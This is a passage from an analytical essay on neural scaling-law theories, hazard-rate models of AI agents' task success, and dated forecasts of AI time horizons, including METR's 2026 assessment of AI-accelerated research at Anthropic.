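This exponent lies between the 0.154 implied by the constants printed in 2022 and the 0.178 implied by the 2024 refit. Liu and Gore also used the constants they fitted to the Chinchilla runs to calculate that the best network is about 64 times as wide as it is deep. Any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the excess loss by less than 5%, which would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly mattered.

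These simple assumptions produce a lot of agreement, but some of it comes from a lenient standard. Liu and Gore count the data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 as both close to one third. But ten times the text leaves 52% of the data term with the smaller exponent and 43% with the larger, a difference that would matter to a developer. They also left runs with little training text out of their fit, because the formula should hold only for well-trained models. The mechanism is still under study. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the expected cube-root growth in some of the network's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it uses, but not in its last layer.

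### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to Bohr's derivation. It predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text, without fitting it to the curve of loss against data.

One property is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. Knowing one word says a good deal about the next, less about the word ten places later and almost nothing about a word 1,000 places later. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the strongest such correlation at each distance n and found that it falls roughly as n^(−β). (This β has nothing to do with the slope of METR's success curves.)

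The other property is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with more context. Even an ideal predictor has some uncertainty, which falls towards a floor as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of earlier tokens it can see.

The derivation then takes three steps:

- A model can use a correlation only if it stands out from chance coincidences in the training text. In a text of D tokens, the noise is proportional to 1/√D, so a hundred times as much text reveals correlations a tenth as strong.
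- Weaker correlations are those between more distant tokens. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest distance the model can use, which grows as D^(1/(2β)). With β = 0.88, a hundred times as much text makes it about 14 times longer.
- A longer usable context leaves less uncertainty. Putting that distance into n^(−γ) gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)). With γ = 0.325, the hundredfold increase in text leaves 43% of the excess.

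Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from uncertainty against context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from correlation against distance | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
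| Excess loss left after ten times the text | 65% | 72% |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of each text and fitted the slope of the loss. On WikiText, the fitted and predicted slopes agreed within their margins of error, even in a fit to all eight points. On TinyStories, they agreed in fits to as many as ten of the first twelve points. A stricter test used a separate learning curve for each context length. These curves look different, but they should coincide once their axes are rescaled using γ and β, and they very nearly did. In most cases, the match became visibly worse when the researchers moved either exponent outside a narrow range.

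The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, so most of the remaining loss comes from context beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining error at those lengths fell faster than the rate predicted for the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

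The measurements are not quite as independent as Bohr's. No one can count every possible context, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most text. Other kinds of model gave nearly the same value, which makes it more plausible that γ is a property of the text. They also had to judge which rate to use for WikiText, whose correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. They used the first because their models could use only a few tens of tokens.

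That range is the most serious limit on using the theory for forecasts. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and no one has shown that one pair of exponents holds all the way to that scale. If the change of slope in WikiText is real, the theory implies that the data exponent should change once a model has enough training text to use context beyond 32 tokens. The theory also applies only when data is the bottleneck, so it does not predict the exponents for parameters or compute, which developers need just as much.

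### Power laws from data that contain none

Most of these accounts trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the data is necessary. They generated "text" from random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, choosing among the links at each point with equal probability. Neither the number of links per point nor the correlations along the walk follow a power law, since the first stays close to its average and the second fade exponentially. The loss of small language models trained on these walks still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

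Sampling noise makes this less surprising. The simplest way to learn such a walk is to count how often each point follows each of the others. The squared error of an estimated probability is proportional to one over the number of observations, so the excess loss falls as 1/D, whatever the data look like. The models did somewhat worse than counting would.

The same team also trained models on progressively simpler versions of real language, including text generated by small networks and, finally, text in which each token depends only on the one before it. The parameter exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. In the simplest text, context beyond one token is useless, so the mechanism that Cagnetta and colleagues describe cannot operate, yet a power law remains. A power law alone therefore isn't enough to identify the mechanism that produced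 it. The result doesn't refute their theory, because they assume that errors within the usable context are a minor part of the loss, and in this text they are the only errors.

| Account | What sets the exponent | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Data on a surface | Dimension of the data, d | 4/d for parameters |
| Skills by frequency | How fast frequencies fall, c | c − 1 for parameters |
| Superposition and softmax | Architecture and training method | 1/3 for parameters and for data |
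| Usable context | Correlations and uncertainty in the text | 0.14 to 0.19 for data, in two small collections |
| Counting | Sampling noise | 1 for data |

These accounts can't all be right about the same models, but more than one mechanism may contribute to the loss. If several do, the one whose contribution falls most slowly eventually dominates, and exponents fitted to small runs will then be too steep for large ones.

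*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, excess loss falls at least as fast as the inverse square root of model size and data. It describes this as consistent with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, but their exponents were below 0.1, and the theorem requires at least one half. Even the exponents of the 2022 formula are well below that. Real losses fall more slowly than the theorem allows, so at least one of its assumptions must fail for real models.

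Because so many theories predict a power law, each is less convincing as the explanation. But a curve that arises under many different conditions is less likely to disappear when developers change their methods, so forecasters can be slightly more confident that the form will last. The theories offer much less assurance about the slope. According to Liu and Gore, the exponents should stay the same with new data and most new designs, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues expect them to change with the text. The two predictions in the table differ by 0.044, with a combined error of about 0.028, so the difference is too small to settle the question. Training identical models on texts with very different correlations would settle it.

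### From step accuracy to task length

Theories of the horizon trend start from the idea that a long task consists of many steps. Suppose that an AI gets each step right with probability p, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for the number of steps gives

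H = ln s / ln p

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step, p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, H is nearly proportional to 1/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slow when the length of task a model can finish is growing exponentially.

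*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to METR's results, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far) is constant, an AI has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times its 50% horizon. The ratio in METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. By eye, his curves fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic ones, with one adjustable number instead of two.

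Ord's account also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, since a falling hazard rate lengthens both by the same factor. But for the horizons to double every seven months, the hazard rate has to halve every seven months, and the account doesn't explain this exponential decline.

### Falling hazards, or different tasks

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. With h for the 50% horizon, one can write it as

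success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, an AI's chance of failing in the next minute falls the longer it has worked without failing. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI systems, all significantly below 1, and 0.37 for people. The next table compares the two curves with METR's logistic curve for an AI with a one-hour horizon, using a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length.

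| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 18 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves give similar estimates near the 50% horizon but differ widely far from it. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better, but not by enough to choose between them. On the fits Ord discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

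A falling hazard suggests that AI systems settle into a task or recover from early mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. For example, if an AI has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest, its overall success rate is 74% on 10-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 25% on 10-hour tasks. The hazard is constant within every task, but the overall success rate falls quickly at first and then slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

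Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the claim in the footnote. If a logistic success curve has a slope of at most 0.69 per doubling, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce it exactly. If the slope is below 0.69, mixtures in which every task has a falling hazard can also reproduce it, as can mixtures in which every task has a rising hazard. The slope is at most 0.69 if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio is less than a tenth. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve. Zhao also fitted a Weibull curve to a simulation with constant hazards and tasks of varying difficulty, and got k = 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord.

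Experiments can get around this by controlling the steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, a 32-billion-parameter model, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 turns.

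Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the hazard rose. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem.

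The running-total task is artificial, and its scoring gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. Still, p was not constant, which contradicts the simple version of the step account. The results also contradict the interpretation of Hamilton's fit that hazards generally fall within a task. A constant hazard remains possible for reasoning models.

### What repeated runs add

METR's repeated runs of the same task give more direct evidence. If an AI had an even chance on every task near its horizon, six independent runs of such a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. In METR's results, GPT-5's runs all succeeded or all failed on about two thirds of such tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all AI systems. An AI's result therefore depends much more on which task it has than on luck during the run. This makes the comparison with radioactive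 decay misleading for a single task, because an AI that has failed a half-hour task five times probably can't do it.

Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. The curve for two successes should therefore lie one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for one success. The gap should be larger than one doubling if the hazard falls during a task, and smaller if it rises.

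In METR's data, no AI system had a gap reliably larger than one doubling. In the original release, the gap was reliably smaller than that for all five of the strongest systems, which suggests rising hazards. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría, who found that requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, compared with the factor of four expected under constant hazards.

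The evidence against falling hazards is stronger than the evidence for rising ones. In the larger TH1.1 release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest systems had a gap reliably below one doubling. The method also assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent, and that long tasks vary in difficulty in the same way as short ones. A fault that affects several runs at once would make the hazard appear to rise. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although he checked the proofs himself.

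Even a firm result could be explained in two ways. An AI's errors might build up during a task, as they did in the running-total experiment, or a task that takes people twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an AI from the start. METR's data can't show which explanation is right, because no task in it appears at more than one length. To test this, an experimenter could cut one project into nested parts of one, two, four and eight hours and have an AI attempt each part many times.

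### From loss to horizon

If lower loss meant fewer mistakes per step, a loss law could supply the missing explanation of the horizon trend. A rough calculation shows how far it falls short. Assume, purely for illustration, that the error per step is proportional to the excess loss and that training compute grows fivefold a year. With a compute exponent of 1/6, the excess loss shrinks each year by a factor of

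5^(1/6) = 1.31

The horizon is nearly proportional to one over the error per step, so it grows by the same factor. At that rate it would double in about two years and seven months.

| Basis | Growth of the horizon per year |
|---|---|
| Loss law, compute exponent 0.154 | 1.28 times |
| Loss law, compute exponent 1/6 | 1.31 times |
| Loss law, compute exponent 0.178 | 1.33 times |
| Horizon doubling every 207 days | 3.4 times |
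| Horizon doubling every 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The dispute over the loss exponent hardly matters here because every fitted value gives roughly the same slow growth. If the error per step falls in proportion to the excess loss, compute would have to grow about 1,500-fold a year to produce the 207-day trend through lower loss alone. Otherwise, the error per step would have to fall as roughly the fifth power of the excess loss to produce that trend, and as roughly the ninth power to produce the faster one.

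Better training methods account for part of the gap. If they tripled the effect of each unit of compute every year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and the horizon 1.6-fold, which is still less than half the growth of the slower trend.

Reasoning is a larger factor, and pretraining loss doesn't capture it. In a version of the running-total task that required the whole sum in one answer, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps without writing out its reasoning. R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. At an 80% success rate, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Differences this large are easily enough to fill the gap for a while. But learning to reason happens only once, so a trend that continues for years needs something that keeps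 improving, such as longer reasoning or more reinforcement learning. The post *METR Time Horizons* discusses both as possible drivers of the recent pace. In either case, the trend would depend on spending that a pretraining law doesn't include.

An AI can also lengthen its horizon by correcting more of its mistakes, without making fewer of them. Suppose it makes an error on one step in 100 but corrects half of those errors. It then has one fatal error per 200 steps and a horizon of about 139 steps. If it learns to correct 95% of them, it has one fatal error per 2,000 steps and a horizon of about 1,386. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, so a loss law that predicted that rate perfectly would not predict the tenfold gain in horizon.

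The repeated runs suggest a more basic problem with the calculation. If most failures come from tasks that an AI can never do, horizons lengthen mainly when AIs gain new abilities, and average error per step is the wrong quantity to track. Learning a rare ability, such as arithmetic, barely changes the average loss. METR could check this with its existing results by comparing successive models on the same tasks. If new abilities matter more, most of the improvement should come from tasks that go from no successes to nearly all successes. If reliability matters more, most of it should come from tasks with mixed results, on which each new model succeeds a little more often.

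## Turning each law into a dated forecast

Forecasting a date from a loss law requires a schedule for compute and training text, and a way to convert loss into ability. The horizon trend requires a starting value, a growth rate and a threshold. These assumptions often change the date more than errors in the fitted curve do.

### From a loss to a date

The schedule is the easier part. If compute grows by a factor g every year, the time it takes to go from C₁ to C₂ is

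years = ln(C₂/C₁) / ln g

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. With the 2022 constants, ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.86, but forecasters cannot tell from a loss of 1.86 what the model will be able to do. The ladder method of Bhagia and colleagues converts loss into test scores, but only for tasks on which small models already show some progress, so it cannot be used for work that no existing model can do.

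Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposed a conversion without this limit. In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. They reasoned that if the judge still couldn't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model could do the work that goes into writing one.

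For a perfect judge, who knows the true probability of every token in human writing, the answer follows from the excess loss. At each token, the judge compares the true probability with the one the model would have given. On text by a person, the logarithm of that ratio averages exactly the excess loss, so the evidence for a human author builds up at that many nats per token. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Chinchilla's excess loss was 0.16 with the 2024 constants, so the judge would need

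4.6 / 0.16 = 29 tokens

or about two lines of print. People are much worse at this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the length by a slowdown factor.

To get a date, a forecaster runs the calculation backwards, from a length of text to an excess loss, then to compute, and then to a year. The next table shows the results for a paper of 10,000 tokens and a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1. The calculation starts from the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, and assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and training methods don't improve. The slowdown factors are only illustrative.

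| Slowdown factor | Excess loss required | Compute, 2024 constants (FLOP) | Year, 2024 constants | Year, 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 0.0005 | 9 × 10³⁷ | 2042 | 2047 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2 × 10³² | 2034 | 2038 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2026 | 2028 |

Changing the slowdown factor moves the forecast date by 16 years or more, and changing the constants moves it by another two to five. Even the least demanding row requires the excess loss to fall to 0.046, which is smaller than the 0.13 gap between the two estimates of the irreducible loss for DeepMind's text (1.69 and 1.82).

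The last step, from convincing text to real ability, is still the weakest. A model that fooled a perfect judge would have to be competent, because the judge would notice a false result or a broken proof. A human reader might miss these errors, so the slowdown factor makes the forecast date earlier but also makes it weaker evidence of real ability. The earliest date in the table has already passed, yet the scientists who judged two AI-written research projects in 2026 rejected both. Barnett and Besiroglu treated their compute figure as something like an upper limit, because developers may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. Training after pretraining is one such way, and the loss law does not account for it.

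### From a horizon to a date

The horizon trend reaches a threshold on this date:

date = starting date + T × log₂(threshold / starting horizon)

T is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at one month, which they counted as 167 working hours because people don't work around the clock. They took the idea partly from Ngo, who had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month for a task would surpass people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when a new employee starts to be useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background to a job as an employee does. (All this assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to such work.)

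Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026. Reaching 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)), or 786 days at the 207-day doubling time. The table repeats the calculation for four of METR's doubling times, including the 110 days from Kinniment and colleagues, and for two other starting horizons, 5 and 40 hours. Five hours is the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, and 40 hours, or one working week, is the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra.

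| Doubling time | From 12 hours, February 2026 | From 5 hours, February 2026 | From 40 hours, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | April 2028 | December 2028 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 110 days | end of March 2027 | August 2027 | April 2027 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2027 |

A forecast starting from 66 hours would have put the month-long horizon in 2026 at all four rates, which Astra's result makes unlikely. The choice of rate changes the date by 15 months if the forecast starts from 12 hours, but by only eight months if it starts from Astra's 40 hours, because about two doublings then remain.

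The forecast date depends as much on the threshold as on the doubling rate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the forecast date for month-long tasks is 2.3 doublings later at 80% success than at 50%. That is 16 months at the slowest rate and seven at the fastest. Setting the task length at a working year of 2,000 hours instead of a month adds 3.6 doublings, or between ten and a half months and two years.

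In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a month-long time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Their discussion section gives a narrower 80% interval, ending in mid-2030. Their central estimate was mid-2029. They got the spread by randomly varying the tasks, runs, models, human times and fitting choices 10,000 times and extending the trend line each time. This left out future changes in the trend and the difference between METR's tasks and real work, which they thought accounted for most of the uncertainty. They said the date could be as early as the start of 2027 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

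The first row of the table gives April 2028, more than a year before their central estimate, although the doubling time is the same. Opus 4.6 was 1.9 doublings above the 207-day line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at that rate 1.9 doublings take 13 months. A forecaster who kept the slow rate and updated only the starting value would therefore have moved the date earlier with each new model, and should have taken this as a sign that the rate was wrong.

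### When each doubling takes less time than the last

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a common reason to doubt that. Someone who can plan a project of several weeks and recover from mistakes already has most of the skills for a project of several months. If the same is true of AI, going from one month to two should take less new ability than going from one hour to two. The expectation that an AI as capable as human experts would have an infinite horizon is another reason for doubt, because a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite.

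The simplest way to model this is to let each doubling take r times as long as the one before. With T for the length of the first doubling, n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of only T/(1 − r). With T at 207 days and r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 2,070 days. Every row of the next table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and has a first doubling time of 207 days.

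| Length of each doubling relative to the last, r | One month (167 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | July 2028 | February 2036 | never |
| 1 | April 2028 | February 2032 | never |
| 0.9 | December 2027 | December 2029 | October 2031 |
| 0.8 | September 2027 | September 2028 | December 2028 |

The dates for a month-long horizon are within ten months of one another, but those for a ten-year horizon are more than seven years apart. Kwa raised this problem in METR's note of January 2026. The timelines model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a parameter of this kind called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Kwa warned that changing this parameter alone can move the date of the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that little data exists to set it. One of the model's developers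 replied that a plain exponential gives 2035 with his own settings, but that he wouldn't put much weight on that date.

The existing data are not enough to determine r. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models. But developers could introduce reasoning models only once. A single change of method produces a line that gets steeper and then stays straight, which is hard to distinguish from a curve that keeps bending upwards when there are only a few years of data.

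Longer tasks may also need abilities that shorter ones don't. Kwa pointed out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. He also found it unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean the ability to do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with no help at all, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two. A better estimate of r would therefore not remove this uncertainty from the table's dates for ten-year tasks.

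### A law in time and a law in inputs

People who forecast technology prices have had a similar argument for decades. Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 based on aircraft production costs, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these and several other formulas on 62 technologies by fitting each formula to the early part of a technology's record and predicting the rest. Wright's law predicted best, but Moore's law was almost as accurate.

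The two did about equally well because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. Writing x for the total made so far, Wright's law is

cost = B × x^(−w)

If x grows as e^(gt), the cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years. Both laws then fit the data perfectly, so the data can't show which will forecast better if production slows. If production starts doubling only every four years, Moore's law still predicts that costs will be 59% lower after eight years, whereas Wright's law predicts 36%.

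Like Moore's law, the horizon trend is exponential in time, with release date standing in for whatever developers were increasing at the time. If the horizon were proportional to training compute and compute grew 3.4-fold a year, the horizon would double every 207 days. If compute growth then slowed to twofold a year in February 2027, the horizon would take a year to double and would reach one month in February 2029 instead of April 2028. A loss law would still work, because the forecaster would enter the lower compute and get a higher loss.

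Compute is the most visible of these inputs, and its growth depends on budgets. A budget that triples every year grows from $10 billion to $810 billion in four years, so growth at that rate has to end fairly soon even if investors stay enthusiastic.

Reinforcement learning compute can grow much faster than total training compute, but only while it is a small share of the total. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten and raise the total by just 9%. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third makes it more than five times larger. If the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 came mostly from the first two increases, it should slow once a developer has made them.

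METR's chart doesn't show spending per task. Reasoning models do better when they write out more steps, and every step costs money. If an AI needs $10 of computing for a task that takes a person one hour at $100, and four times as much each time the task length doubles, then both cost $1,000 at ten hours, and the person is cheaper for longer tasks. The horizon could keep growing past ten hours, but few customers would have a reason to use the AI for tasks that long. The break-even length increases as computing prices fall, so a forecast of when AI will take over some kind of work needs an estimate of how fast they will fall.

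Progress also depends on researchers finding better methods, and AI now does part of that work. AI's contribution grows as AI improves, which makes it harder to forecast than a budget, and until November 2026 outsiders had almost no independent evidence about it.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out that month. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and saw internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

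The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% is taken literally, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without its help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

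Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.9 figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, for a different reason. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. She also mentions an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

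Outsiders can't check much more than this. thezvi describes a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's opinion deserves some weight, since it saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But a forecaster who uses 1.9 as an input is relying more on METR's judgement than on any calculation that others can repeat.

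Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the rate of overall progress would also require a surprisingly large effect on researchers. She treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so their growth rates add. If software supplied half of past growth and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the combined rate. If it supplied two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

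Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the pace of software improvement depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, so it grows only as the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes software improves two to three times faster, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

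Other evidence suggests a smaller factor, or at least doesn't establish one that large. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If the true gain were threefold, Cotra's model would make software progress √3, or about 1.7, times as fast and overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, which is near the lower estimates from the benchmark scores. This calculation isn't conclusive, because the square root is itself an assumption, but it gives some reason to doubt that AI alone has doubled the pace.

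### Slower or faster from here

Growth may slow because most of the known causes of the recent pace can't be repeated indefinitely. Developers can add reasoning only once, reinforcement learning can't grow faster than the total budget for long, and budgets can't keep tripling forever. Naam adds, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that progress on OpenAI's real research tasks was already much slower at an 80% success rate than the benchmark trend implied. Developers might also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do in September 2026.

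Progress could accelerate further if AI-assisted research does more than replace these causes. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute would become a serious bottleneck within twelve months, although it wasn't confident and its view had changed several times as it learned more. So far AI has contributed mostly as an assistant, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. If AI becomes able to do so, the effect could be much larger than anything in the current data. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said after the report that he had been seriously wrong.

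Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on two quantities that nobody has measured well. Suppose that each doubling of capability multiplies research output by u but makes the next doubling d times harder. The next doubling then takes d/u times as long, so d/u plays the role of r in the formula for shrinking doublings. If u is 2 and d is 1.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If d is 2.5 instead, each takes a quarter longer, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the research. A speed-up over one year shows that AI has raised output, but it is weak evidence of how quickly further doublings are getting harder.

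The disagreement affects some forecasts much more than others. The last table starts from Astra's 40-hour time horizon in September 2026 and assumes that time horizons double every 110 days.

| What happens to the doubling time | One month (167 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthens to 207 days in January 2027 | July 2027 | June 2031 |
| Stays at 110 days | April 2027 | May 2029 |
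| Shrinks by a fifth with each doubling | March 2027 | December 2027 |

The argument over causes matters little for planning around month-long software tasks of the kind METR uses, because the two forecast dates are only four months apart. For ten-year projects, the dates are three and a half years apart, and the horizon chart is almost no help in choosing between them.
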